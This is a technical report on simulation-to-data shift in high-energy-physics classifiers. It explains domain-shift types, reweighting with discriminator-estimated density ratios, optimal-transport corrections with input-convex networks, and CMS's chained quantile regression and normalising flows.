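# Simulation-to-data shift: correcting a classifier trained on simulation so that it works on real data

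## What is simulation-to-data shift?

Simulation-to-data shift is the difference between the simulated examples a classifier is trained on and the real data it is later applied to. A classifier is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes an example's measured features and returns a score for each possible class. If the simulation is inaccurate in features that the classifier relies on, the classifier's error rates on real data differ from those measured in simulation, and any result calculated from the simulated rates is biased.

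Machine learning researchers call the simulated examples the *source* and the real data the *target*. Every source example is labeled with its true class, while target examples usually have no labels. *Domain adaptation* is any method that uses target data to make a model trained on the source work on the target. Particle physicists had their own version of this before they adopted the term. *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics* (Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler, 2022) equates domain adaptation with "data-based calibration", in which physicists adjust a simulation until it matches a control sample of real data.

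Physicists call the problem systematics, statisticians call it model misspecification, and machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift, as Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues note in *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a review of the subject for physicists. These terms overlap but are not exact synonyms. In the review, for example, a simulator that reproduces every observed distribution through the wrong mechanism still counts as misspecified, although no comparison of source with target could reveal the error.

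### Jets, taggers and control regions

Much of the best evidence on this problem comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, where protons collide at very high energy. The collisions produce quarks and gluons, which no detector can observe individually. Each turns into a narrow spray of particles called a *jet*. A *tagger* is a classifier that estimates, from the particles in a jet, which kind of particle started it. Jets from bottom quarks usually contain a particle that travels a few millimetres to centimetres before it decays, so some of their tracks start away from the collision point. A fast top quark produces a jet with three prongs. Most jets come from light quarks and gluons and have neither feature. Physicists try to separate the rarer signal jets from this background.

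Training a tagger takes millions of labelled jets. Real data doesn't record which particle started a given jet, but a simulation program generates that particle itself, so the label is already known. According to Greif's doctoral thesis, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), the two large LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, both train their taggers on simulation for this reason. Labelling real jets is possible in principle but much more complicated. The number of jets needed is another reason to use simulation, since both experiments now train their taggers for bottom and charm jets on roughly a hundred million jets.

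Physicists do, however, know the composition of some selections of real data well, even though they cannot label each jet with certainty. Such a selection is called a *control region*. Greif describes the usual one for top jets. A collision sometimes produces a pair of top quarks, one of which decays to an easily recognised lepton (an electron or a muon), a neutrino and a bottom jet, while the other decays entirely into a jet. Physicists select collisions with such a lepton and collect the jets on the opposite side, which are, to a good approximation, all top jets. The selection doesn't use the tagger, so they can use this sample to measure how often the tagger identifies a top jet in real data.

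### Why simulations differ from data

A program simulates a jet in several steps, each of which can introduce errors. It first calculates how quarks and gluons inside the protons collide. It then models how the outgoing quarks and gluons radiate more quarks and gluons (the parton shower) and how these bind into observable particles (hadronization). Finally, it simulates the detector's response.

The theory is approximate because physicists calculate the strong force as a series of ever smaller terms and have to cut the series off. At low energies the series breaks down, so programs rely on models instead. Two widely used programs, Pythia and Herwig, model both the parton shower and hadronization differently, and they produce measurably different jets from the same starting particles. Physicists often use the difference between the two programs as a rough proxy for the difference between either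 program and nature.

Errors in the detector simulation are more mundane. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) lists imperfect knowledge of the material in the tracking detector, small misalignments, uncertainty in the energy scale of the calorimeter (the part that measures energy), and false tracks formed when unrelated signals happen to line up. Noise is another source of error. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues sort such faults into four kinds: structural (the physical model is incomplete), numerical (finite resolution and similar approximations), distributional (a wrong statistical assumption, such as Gaussian noise where the real errors have heavy tails), and observational (instrument and selection effects that are hard to characterise).

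The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*, calls it impractical to correct each faulty variable separately, because the correlations between the variables also differ between simulation and data. Some discrepancies have also gone unexplained for years. When a cosmic ray strikes the atmosphere, it produces a shower of particles, and simulated showers contain a different number of muons from real ones. Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, cites this "muon puzzle" as an unresolved mismatch.

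### Types of shift

Let *x* be the features of an example and *y* its class. The source and the target each have a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors as either p(x|y)p(y) or p(y|x)p(x). Here p(x|y) is the distribution of the features within each class, p(y) gives the class proportions, p(y|x) is the probability of each class given the features, and p(x) is the distribution of the features across all classes. The types of shift differ in which of these factors changes between the source and the target.

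- *Conditional shift*: examples of the same class look different in source and target, so p(x|y) changes. A faulty hadronization model causes this.
- *Label shift*: each class looks the same in both, but the proportions p(y) differ. This happens when a simulated sample contains half top jets and the real sample contains far fewer.
- *Covariate shift*: the features have a different distribution p(x), but an example with given features has the same probability of belonging to each class, so p(y|x) stays fixed.

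"Conditional shift" has more than one meaning in the literature. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists it as another name for concept shift, a change in p(y|x). In this report, it always means a change in p(x|y), which is also how Kharuk uses it.

According to *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), most existing work concerns covariate shift and label shift. Both are convenient because each assumes that one of the conditional distributions is the same in source and target. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that the analysis of covariate shift takes the target distribution of the features as known, which unlabelled data can supply, whereas under label shift the analyst must infer the class proportions in the target.

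The factorization p(x|y)p(y) is more natural for simulated data, because a simulator starts from a particle and produces a jet, so it encodes p(x|y) directly. A tagger then predicts the cause, the particle, from its effect, the jet. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* reports that research on causality associates label shift with predicting causes from effects, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. An error in the physics or the detector model changes p(x|y) and, in general, p(y|x) too, so the covariate-shift assumption fails.

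### An example with one feature

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature. In simulation, this feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for background, N(0,1), or 2 for signal, N(2,1). The sample contains equal numbers of signal and background examples. The classifier accepts every example with a feature value above 1, halfway between the two means. This cut keeps 84.1% of the signal (the signal efficiency) and 15.9% of the background. The purity, which is the fraction of accepted examples that are signal, is 84%.

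| | Signal fraction before cut | Signal kept | Background kept | Purity after cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% |
| Data with conditional shift | 50% | 75.8% | 9.7% | 89% |
| Data with label shift | 10% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 37% |

If both classes sit 0.3 lower in the data than in the simulation, which is a conditional shift, the same cut keeps only 75.8% of the signal and 9.7% of the background. Out of 10,000 real examples, half of them signal, it accepts 3,790 signal and 484 background examples. A physicist who knows how much background remains, subtracts it, and divides by the simulated signal efficiency of 84.1% gets about 4,500 signal examples, 10% below the true 5,000. If the physicist also takes the background efficiency from simulation, they subtract 793 background examples instead of 484, and the final count is 17% too low. The error isn't visible in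 the accepted sample, which is purer than it would be without the shift.

Label shift changes the purity but not the efficiencies. Suppose that each class looks the same as in the simulation but signal makes up only 10% of the data. A signal count that uses the efficiencies is still correct, but the purity drops from 84% to 37%, so most of the examples that the classifier accepts as signal are background. An example exactly at the cut had an even chance of being signal in the simulation but has a 10% chance in the data. Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler note that the output of such a classifier is no longer the probability of signal. They add that particle physicists rarely read scores as probabilities, which protects them from this particular mistake.

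A covariate shift would leave the probability of signal at the cut at 50%. The conditional shift raises it to 65% and the label shift lowers it to 10%, so neither is a covariate shift.

### Where a correction can act

A neural network's inner layers turn the input features into a *representation*, a vector of numbers that summarises the example. Its last layers, the *head*, turn this vector into class scores. *Mind the Gap* (Algren, Golling and colleagues, 2025) studies a tagger in which the representation of interest has 128 numbers and the head produces ten scores, one for each type of jet. A mismatch between simulation and data can therefore be corrected in three places: the input features, the representation or the scores.

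Researchers can correct the inputs by changing the values or weights of the simulated examples before the classifier receives them. They can correct the representation, during or after training, so that simulated and real examples produce similar vectors. They can also correct the outputs, for instance by measuring the classifier's efficiency in a control region and multiplying the simulated efficiency by a *scale factor*, the ratio of the efficiency in data to that in simulation.

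In the one-feature example, an input correction would subtract 0.3 from every simulated value. An output correction would leave the values unchanged and apply a scale factor of 0.90 to the signal and 0.61 to the background. The choice hardly matters with one feature. But when there are hundreds of correlated features, nobody can work out the right displacement by inspection, so it has to be estimated with a method such as optimal transport, which looks for the smallest movement that makes two distributions agree.

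To find out whether source and target differ at all, researchers often train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell source examples from target examples. They summarise its success by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random target example above a random source example. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the conditional-shift case above, the best possible discriminator reaches an AUC of only 0.56, and in the label-shift case it reaches 0.67. The size of the AUC is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm: the signal count is 10% off in the case with the lower AUC and correct in the case with the higher one. (The same measure also describes taggers, with signal and background in place of target and source.)

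### Why a more powerful network can be more sensitive

Training rewards a network for using any difference between the classes in the simulation, even one that doesn't exist in nature. A small classifier with a few well-understood inputs can exploit only a few such differences. A large network that receives every particle in a jet can exploit faint correlations among hundreds of numbers, and simulators are least reliable in such details. Kharuk writes that when simulation and data differ, "the more powerful the model, the more fragile its predictions", and that the output doesn't show when an input lies outside the region covered by the training data.

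The ATLAS top-tagging study tested this on six taggers by varying the simulated jets within the known uncertainties and recording how much each tagger's performance changed. According to Greif, who worked on the study, the best tagger, ParticleNet, wrongly accepts one background jet in 156 at a cut that keeps half of the top jets. The energy flow network, whose design makes it insensitive to very soft particles and to the splitting of one particle into two parallel ones, accepts one in 24. ParticleNet also had the largest uncertainty and the energy flow network the smallest. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of model for the parton shower and hadronization. An image-recognition network called ResNet50 had the worst performance and still had a large uncertainty, so a weaker tagger is not necessarily more robust. These uncertainties are estimates of how far data and simulation could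 differ, and the study checked them against a scale factor from real data only for its simplest tagger.

Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, measured how the shift affects a physical result. They trained a large and a small network on Pythia jets to separate quark jets from gluon jets, then used each to estimate the fraction of quark jets in a mixed sample. On Pythia jets, both recovered the true fraction of 0.50. On Herwig jets, which stood in for real data, the large network gave 0.296 and the small one 0.336, a small difference compared with the error they share. After correction by reweighting, the large network gave 0.529 ± 0.006 and the small one 0.478 ± 0.017. The paper classes only the small network as unbiased, though at this fraction that is largely because its error bar is wider. The small network's advantage is clearer at a true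 fraction of 0.25, where the corrected estimates were 0.305 for the large network and 0.268 for the small one.

Results from real data are more mixed. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* compares GN2, a transformer network that works directly on particle tracks, with its simpler predecessor DL1d, and finds similar agreement between data and simulation for both. At a standard cut, DL1d wrongly accepts 3.5 times as many charm jets in data as GN2 does, so GN2's improvement in simulation carried over to real data. Greif looks at a longer series of ATLAS taggers and concludes that the gap between simulated and measured performance has grown with the move to transformers. These findings are compatible, because the gap may have widened over several generations without widening much at the latest step.

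The size of a simulation's errors seems to matter less than whether the classifier depends on the features they affect. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) gives a clear example from an older CERN experiment. The simulation misdescribes the number of photons and neutral hadrons per jet and the rate at which particles lose energy in the tracking detector. These errors barely affect the network's scores for bottom and charm jets, but the same network's score for strange-quark jets, for which these variables are most important, shows a much larger discrepancy between simulation and data.

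Poorly simulated variables are often the informative ones, so removing them can weaken the classifier. *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (2026), which describes a search for cosmic gamma rays with an air-shower detector, gives muon density as an example. Muon density is often a main way of distinguishing types of primary particle, so a classifier without it would lose much of its ability to find gamma rays.

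## Should simulated events be reweighted or moved?

A classifier would lose much of its power without its poorly simulated features, so physicists usually keep them and correct the simulation. Pollard and Windischhofer (2021), in *Transport away your problems*, divide such corrections into two kinds. A simulated event has a vector of values x and a weight w, the number of events it counts as. *Reweighting* changes only w, and *transport* changes only x. Physicists also call these vertical and horizontal calibration, because reweighting raises or lowers the bars of a histogram, while transport moves events sideways between bars. Both work on any vector of numbers, so x can be a classifier's inputs, its representation or its scores.

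In the one-feature example above, subtracting 0.3 from every simulated value is transport. Reweighting would instead give more weight to simulated events with low values and less to those with high values, so that the weighted histogram of each class matches the data. Both work well with one feature and a small shift, but they behave very differently when there are many features.

### Estimating the density ratio

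The weight that makes the simulation match the data is the density ratio

s(x) = p_data(x) / p_sim(x).

If a certain kind of event is twice as common in the data as in the simulation, each simulated event of that kind should count twice. The traditional way to estimate s is to fill one histogram from the data and one from the simulation, then divide the first by the second in each bin. According to *Learning Minimal-Deviation Corrections for Multi-Dimensional Mismodelling in HEP Simulations* (2026), one-dimensional reweighting is still the most widely used correction in collider physics. But histograms stop working beyond a few dimensions. With ten bins per feature, five features need 100,000 bins, and reweighting cannot correct a bin that has no simulated events.

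A discriminator can estimate the ratio without bins. Suppose that it returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1, that the two samples have the same total weight, and that training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss

L = −∫ [p_data(x) ln f(x) + p_sim(x) ln(1 − f(x))] dx.

A sufficiently flexible network can choose f(x) separately at every x, so it can minimise the loss point by point. Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives p_data/f = p_sim/(1 − f), and therefore

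f(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_sim(x)), so that f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = s(x).

An event with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. A good AUC doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because the AUC depends only on how the network ranks events, while the weights depend on the scores themselves. A small error in a score near 1 can change the weight a lot. For example, raising the score from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques*, used this method to correct simulated electron showers. It tuned a rescaling of the classifier's output after training and capped all weights at 100.

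### The dilution factor

Unequal weights make averages over a sample less precise, because a few events with large weights dominate them. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw². It equals the number of events N when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single event has all the weight. The dilution factor ρ is N / N_eff.

For a large sample, Σw is close to N times E_sim[s], the average of s over simulated events, and Σw² is close to N times E_sim[s²]. This gives ρ = E_sim[s²] / (E_sim[s])². The denominator is 1, because multiplying p_sim by p_data/p_sim and integrating gives the integral of p_data. The numerator is ∫ p_data²/p_sim dx, which is the average of s over real events. Hence

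ρ = E_data[s] = 1 + χ²,

where χ² = ∫ (p_data − p_sim)²/p_sim dx is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

Normal distributions show how fast ρ can grow. If a feature follows N(0,1) in simulation and N(δ,1) in data, the ratio of the densities is s(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and its average over the data is exp(δ²). For a shift of 0.3 this is 1.09, so reweighting costs about 9% of the effective sample. With several independent features, the density ratios multiply and the exponents add. In general, for two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and a difference Δ between their means,

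ρ = exp(d²), with d² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ.

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the means in standard deviations, accounting for correlations. Algren and colleagues derive this result but misprint the exponent as ΔᵀΣΔ. The exponent needs the inverse covariance, because otherwise the dilution would depend on the units chosen for each feature.

Suppose there are 128 independent features with unit variance, each shifted by 0.2. Each shift looks small on its own, since a discriminator that uses only one feature reaches an AUC of 0.56. A discriminator that uses all 128 reaches 0.945. Here d² = 128 × 0.04 = 5.12, so ρ = exp(5.12) ≈ 167, and a million simulated events count as about 6,000. Half of the events get weights below 0.08, while the heaviest 1% carry almost half of the total weight.

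Even the loss is hard to measure in this case. Half of the expected sum of squared weights comes from events more than 4.5 standard deviations from the simulated mean in the direction of the shift, and a million simulated events contain only about three of these. The effective sample size calculated from the weights will therefore vary between simulated samples and will often be too large.

Correlations between features can raise or lower the dilution. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and each is shifted by 0.2. If both shift in the same direction, ρ is 1.04. If they shift in opposite directions, ρ is 2.2, because the simulation contains few events in which one feature is high and the other low. Using weights to correct an error in how features vary together can therefore cause a lot of dilution, even when each feature on its own looks nearly right.

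Errors in the width are worse because they can make ρ infinite. If the means agree but the variances differ, p_data²/p_sim is proportional to exp(−x²(1/σ_data² − 1/(2σ_sim²))). Once the data variance reaches twice the simulated variance, this function no longer falls off at large x, and ρ is infinite even though both distributions are positive everywhere. To keep ρ finite, the simulation's tails must also fall off slowly enough. A single direction with this problem makes ρ infinite, even among hundreds of others. Smaller errors accumulate across features. A data variance 20% above the simulated one gives ρ = 1.02 for one feature but about 14 for 128 independent features.

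CMS ran into this problem with two features from its hadron calorimeter, for which data and simulation disagreed strongly. Correcting them would have required very uneven weights, so CMS left them out of the reweighting. It could do this because its particle-identification classifier hardly uses them. CMS also compared many settings of the reweighting model for one end of the detector. Over much of the range, the settings that gave better agreement with data left a smaller effective sample.

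### Moving events with a transport map

A transport map T replaces each simulated x by T(x). The moved events follow a distribution called the *pushforward* of p_sim through T. The correction achieves closure if the pushforward equals p_data, which means that every region has the same probability in the moved simulation as in the data.

Many maps satisfy this condition. In the one-feature example, the background follows N(0,1) in simulation and N(−0.3,1) in data, so T(x) = x − 0.3 satisfies it. So does T(x) = −0.3 − x, although it turns the most signal-like background events into the least signal-like ones. Pollard and Windischhofer give a two-dimensional example in which simulated events fill a square evenly and real events fill a rotated copy of it. Rotating every event satisfies the condition, and so does a more complicated map that moves events partly towards or away from the centre.

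Physicists therefore need another criterion, and they usually choose the map that moves events the least. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) justifies this by the knowledge that a simulation already contains, from the theory of particle showers to earlier measurements of how heavy quarks turn into hadrons. The correction should disturb this as little as possible. Formally, the optimal transport map minimises the average squared distance

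∫ p_sim(x) ‖x − T(x)‖² dx

among all maps that achieve closure. The square matters. Pollard and Windischhofer illustrate this with a row of books that has to shift one place to the right. Someone can move every book by one place or take the leftmost book and put it at the far right end, and the total distance is the same. With squared distances, the single long move costs more, so the tie disappears.

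Under *Brenier's theorem*, as stated in *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025), there is exactly one optimal map, and it is the gradient of a convex function. This holds if both distributions have finite second moments and the source has a density, so that no single point carries positive probability.

A swap argument shows how convexity arises. Suppose an optimal map sends x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂. Exchanging the two destinations cannot reduce the total squared distance. Expanding the squares turns this condition into (x₁ − x₂)·(y₁ − y₂) ≥ 0, so the map never reverses the relative direction of two events. Gradients of convex functions have this property.

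In one dimension, the condition means that the map keeps events in order. The event at the 10th percentile of the simulation must go to the 10th percentile of the data, and so on for every percentile. This is *quantile matching*, which physicists used long before they called it transport. If F_sim and F_data are the cumulative distributions, then T(x) = F_data⁻¹(F_sim(x)). For two normal distributions, this becomes

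T(x) = μ_data + (σ_data/σ_sim)(x − μ_sim).

Pollard and Windischhofer give this formula, as do Gambhir and colleagues. Algren and colleagues misprint it as (σ_data/σ_sim)(x − μ_sim + μ_data), which gives the wrong mean unless the widths are equal or μ_data is zero. ATLAS already calibrates the energies of muons, electrons and jets in essentially this way, by correcting the mean and width of nearly normal distributions.

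The preference for small movements is an assumption about the simulation's errors, and it can be wrong. In the example with the squares, the detector might really be rotated relative to its description in the simulation. Rotating each event would then be the right correction, but a rotation isn't the gradient of any function, so the least-squares method produces the other map. The corrected distribution is still right, but individual events end up in the wrong places. Pollard and Windischhofer propose changing the definition of distance. A physicist who trusts the simulated distance from the centre can penalize radial movement more heavily, which suppresses it.

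### How two networks find the map

With many features, there is no formula for the optimal map, so a network has to learn it from samples. Searching for the map directly is difficult because only maps that achieve closure are allowed. Rewriting the problem avoids this difficulty, because the networks then only have to be convex.

Expanding ½‖x − T(x)‖² gives ½‖x‖² + ½‖T(x)‖² − x·T(x). The averages of the first two terms are the same for every map that achieves closure, so minimising the distance is equivalent to maximising the average of x·T(x). For any convex function f, define h(x) as the largest value of x·y − f(y) over all y. Then x·y ≤ f(y) + h(x) for all x and y, so E_data[f] + E_sim[h] is an upper bound on the average of x·T(x) for any map that achieves closure. By optimal transport theory, the lowest such bound equals the maximum, and the gradient of the corresponding h is the optimal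 map.

Calculating h would require a separate search over y for every simulated event. *Optimal transport mapping via input convex neural networks* (Makkuva, Taghvaei and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by training a second convex network, g, whose gradient ∇g(x) proposes the best y. The combined objective is

L(f, g) = E_data[f(y)] + E_sim[x·∇g(x) − f(∇g(x))],

which f has to minimise and g has to maximise. Training then goes as follows:

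1. Draw a batch of real events y and a batch of simulated events x.
2. Calculate ∇g(x), the proposed new position of each simulated event.
3. Update g to increase x·∇g(x) − f(∇g(x)). The first term favours positions that line up with the original ones, and the second favours positions where f is low.
4. After several updates of g, update f once to decrease L. This lowers f where there are more real events than moved simulated ones and raises it where there are fewer, so the next updates of g send simulated events to the places that lack them.
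5. Repeat until neither network can improve. The map is then T(x) = ∇g(x).

The procedure resembles the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In their simplest test, with one feature, Pollard and Windischhofer updated g ten times for each update of f. After about half an hour on a laptop, the corrected simulation agreed with the target to about 5% in each bin. Larger problems take longer. A map for a jet tagger's 128-number representation took Algren and colleagues about 48 hours on a consumer graphics card.

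Both networks must be convex in their inputs, which an ordinary network is not. An *input-convex network* guarantees this through its construction. Each layer computes

h_{i+1} = σ(W_i h_i + V_i x + b_i),

where h_i is the output of the previous layer and x is the original input, which enters again at every layer. The entries of W_i must not be negative, and the activation function σ must be convex and must never decrease. As *Point Cloud Classification via Deep Set Linearized Optimal Transport* (2024) explains, sums of convex functions with non-negative coefficients are convex, and so is a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function. The whole network is therefore convex, layer by layer. The entries of V_i can have any sign, because a linear function of x is convex either way. These restrictions do not exclude any solutions, since such networks can approximate every convex function.

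The activation function needs a smooth slope because the map is the gradient of the network. With the common ReLU activation, which consists of two straight lines, the gradient would be constant over whole regions, so all events in a region would land on the same point. Pollard and Windischhofer also penalize negative network weights in the loss instead of resetting them to zero after each step, which they found made training more stable.

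A control region usually contains some background. If physicists trust the simulated background, they can fix g(x) = ½‖x‖² for background events. The gradient of this function is x, so these events stay where they are, and only signal events move to correct the mismatch. In one test, half of the events were background, and the corrected total of signal and background still agreed with the target to about 5% in each bin. But this method requires a known background fraction.

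### Which operation to choose

The choice usually depends most on how much the simulation and data overlap. Transport needs no overlap because it can move events into regions that the simulation left empty, which reweighting can't do. For this reason, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues consider transport more promising in high-dimensional spaces. Transport also leaves event weights unchanged, so it avoids diluting the sample's statistical power.

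Transport also keeps the number of events fixed. Weights average to 1 on the sample used to derive them, but not necessarily on another one, so reweighting can change the total number of events the simulation predicts. This can be an improvement if the simulation really did mispredict the selected region. But physicists must apply transport before they select events on any of the corrected features, because events can cross the selection boundary when they move.

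Reweighting leaves each event as the simulator produced it, so relations between its values, such as the conservation of energy, remain intact. Transport can break such relations or move events to impossible values. In the CMS study, it moved 0.015% of events into a gap between zero and the smallest positive value of one feature. Weights can also be applied at the end of an analysis, whereas moving the inputs means running the classifier again. If physicists carry the statistical errors through the analysis, large weights increase those errors where the simulation is poor, which serves as a warning.

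ATLAS reports two drawbacks of transport from its correction of tagger scores. The first is that transport cannot yet fit the fractions of the different jet types in the same data used to derive the correction, as ATLAS's older method does. ATLAS therefore took the fractions from simulation and derived additional maps to cover their uncertainty. The second is that transport may give larger statistical fluctuations than weights when physicists evaluate uncertainties by applying a slightly different correction to the same events and comparing the histograms. Weights keep each event in the same bin, so most of the random variation cancels, whereas transport moves some events between bins, which adds noise.

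Neither reweighting nor moving events is safe when the correction is applied to a sample whose composition differs from that of the sample used to derive it. Gambhir and colleagues demonstrate this for moving events, using normal distributions. Suppose the true energies follow N(0,1) in some units, and the simulated detector adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 while the real detector adds errors of 1.5. The correct map for this sample multiplies each measured value by 1.27. If a physicist applies it to a second sample, whose true mean is 1, the corrected mean is 1.27, although it should stay at 1 because both detectors are right on average. Weights derived from the first sample do worse in this example, moving the mean to 1.63 and increasing the total number of events by 17%. Gambhir and colleagues know of no data-based correction that avoids this dependence on the sample's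 composition.

Physicists reduce the problem by making the correction depend on quantities that differ between samples. ATLAS derives a map that varies with the jet's momentum, using networks that are convex in the scores but not in the momentum. CMS first trains a classifier on the electron's momentum, its direction and the general activity in the event, and uses it to remove differences in these quantities. A second classifier, trained on all features, then learns only how showers differ at a given momentum and direction. The resulting weights still distorted the distributions of those quantities by a few percent. A transport map avoids this because it leaves the quantities unchanged.

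The CMS study is also a direct comparison on real data, with about 10 million real and 19 million simulated showers. For transport, CMS used a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that converts events into simple random noise and back. The network has a switch that marks each event as simulated or real. CMS converts a simulated event to noise with the switch set to simulation, then converts it back with the switch set to data. Algren and colleagues point out that such a flow doesn't generally find the map that moves events the least.

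CMS judged both methods by how well they corrected the score of its particle-identification classifier in three parts of the detector. It measured the remaining disagreement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one distribution has to move to match the other. Reweighting reduced this distance by factors of 16 to 45, and the flow by factors of 7 to 19. Reweighting did better at both ends of the detector, and the flow did slightly better in the central part. Only the flow corrected the two hadron-calorimeter features, for which the weights would have been too uneven. These results show that reweighting can work at least as well as moving events when there are about 15 features and the mismatch is moderate. Where necessary, CMS suggests first moving the features that disagree strongly, then reweighting to remove the remaining differences.

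## How can the inputs be corrected?

Physicists can correct a classifier's inputs at the earliest stage by improving the simulator itself, which Cruz-Martinez and colleagues prefer where possible. They can calculate more terms of the theory, increase the simulation's resolution or describe the detector more accurately. If an error remains, they can *tune* the simulator, which means adjusting its free parameters until it reproduces control measurements. Physicists can fit hadronization models to data in this way.

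Tuning changes all the features of an event together, including features that nobody compared with data. But it can only remove an error if some setting of the parameters would remove it. CMS simulates electron showers with a tuned version of Pythia and a detailed model of its detector, but the simulated showers still differ clearly from real ones. One cause, besides the errors in noise and detector material mentioned earlier, is radiation damage, which changes the detector over time. In September 2022, a cooling problem also disabled about 7% of the channels at one end of the electromagnetic calorimeter. CMS tried to reproduce the dead region in its simulation, but according to *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques*, the edges of the simulated region often don't line up with those in the data.

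Tuning also affects later corrections. A correction derived from data describes the difference between the data and one version of the simulation, so physicists have to recheck it whenever they change the generator or its tuning.

### Leaving features out

Another option is to remove badly simulated features from the classifier's inputs. This sacrifices little performance when the classifier hardly uses them, but badly simulated features are often the informative ones, as the example of muon density showed. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently flexible network can reconstruct a missing feature from the others. For example, if a simulation gets the number of particles per jet wrong, removing that number achieves little when the network still receives every particle, because it can count them. Physicists then have to train the network to avoid using this information, or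 keep the feature and correct it.

### Why correcting features one at a time fails

The simplest corrections treat each feature separately. CMS corrects electron energies with the Z boson, which can decay into two electrons and so produces a peak at a known mass. It shifts the energies in the data until the peak is at the same mass as in the simulation. It then adds random errors to the simulated energies until the simulated peak is as wide as the real one. Quantile matching is more general because it can correct the whole shape of a feature's distribution, not only its mean and width.

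But no correction of this kind looks at how features vary together. Suppose a classifier uses two features, x₁ and x₂, which both follow N(0,1) in simulation and in data. Their correlation is 0.8 in simulation and 0.5 in data. Quantile matching compares the two distributions of x₁, finds them identical and changes nothing. The same happens for x₂. Yet the variance of the difference between two such features is

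Var(x₁ − x₂) = 1 + 1 − 2r,

where r is their correlation. This is 0.4 in simulation and 1.0 in data. If the classifier accepts events in which the two features differ by less than 1, it accepts 88.6% of simulated events and only 68.3% of real ones. A physicist who checked the histogram of each feature would find perfect agreement and still overestimate the efficiency by 30%.

Correcting one input separately can make the simulation agree less well with real data. If a simulation overestimates two energies by 5% each, their ratio is still right. Correcting only one of them makes the ratio wrong by about 5%.

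### Correcting features in a chain

CMS addressed this problem in its study of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. About 0.23% of Higgs bosons decay this way, but the photons' energies can be measured precisely, so the decays form a narrow peak in the mass of the photon pair. The largest background comes from collisions that produce two real photons without a Higgs boson. Most of the rest comes from jets misidentified as photons, typically because they contain a particle that decays into two nearly parallel photons. CMS rejects such jets with a classifier based on shower shape and *isolation*, the energy of other particles near the photon. In an earlier analysis, errors in the simulation of this classifier were the largest source of systematic uncertainty.

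The solution in *Measurement of the Higgs boson inclusive and differential fiducial production cross sections* (CMS Collaboration, 2022) was *chained quantile regression*. It puts the features in order and corrects the first by quantile matching. It then corrects the second by quantile matching among events that have the same value of the first, and so on. In the example above, x₁ stays as it is. At a given x₁, the second feature has mean 0.8x₁ and variance 0.36 in simulation, but mean 0.5x₁ and variance 0.75 in data. The chain therefore replaces x₂ by

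x₂′ = 0.5x₁ + √(0.75/0.36) (x₂ − 0.8x₁) ≈ 1.44x₂ − 0.65x₁.

The new feature still has variance 1, and its correlation with x₁ is now 0.5, as in the data.

In practice, CMS had to learn these conditional distributions. For each feature, it trained 21 boosted decision trees on data and another 21 on simulation. Each predicts one quantile of the feature from the photon's momentum and direction, the general activity in the event and the features earlier in the chain. To limit the work, CMS sorted the features into three groups and built chains only within each group. It tried different orders for each chain and kept the one that gave the best correction.

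Isolation needed special treatment because many photons have an isolation of exactly zero, while the rest form a smooth tail. The zeros occur because the detector ignores deposits below a threshold. If the fraction at zero differs between simulation and data, quantile matching cannot correct it, since events with identical values would need different corrected values. CMS therefore moved randomly chosen events between zero and the tail until the fractions agreed, then corrected the tail.

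After the correction, the classifier's scores in simulation matched those in data to within 1% in the central part of the calorimeter and 5% at its ends. The resulting uncertainty on the rate of Higgs production fell from 5% in the earlier analysis to 1.5%.

### Normalising flows

A chain needs many separate models, and CMS's version leaves out correlations between groups. A normalising flow, the invertible network described earlier, can correct all features at once. It turns each event x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length, and training makes z follow a simple distribution q, usually independent standard normals. Since f is invertible, the density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula,

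ln p(x) = ln q(f(x)) + ln |det J_f(x)|,

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. Training adjusts f to make the average of this expression over the training events as large as possible. The first term is large when events land near the centre of q. The second measures how much f stretches the space around x, and it stops the network from simply squeezing all events into the centre.

With one normally distributed feature, the best function for converting it to noise is f(x) = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. Converting a simulated event to noise with the simulation's μ and σ, and then back with the data's μ and σ, gives the same result as quantile matching.

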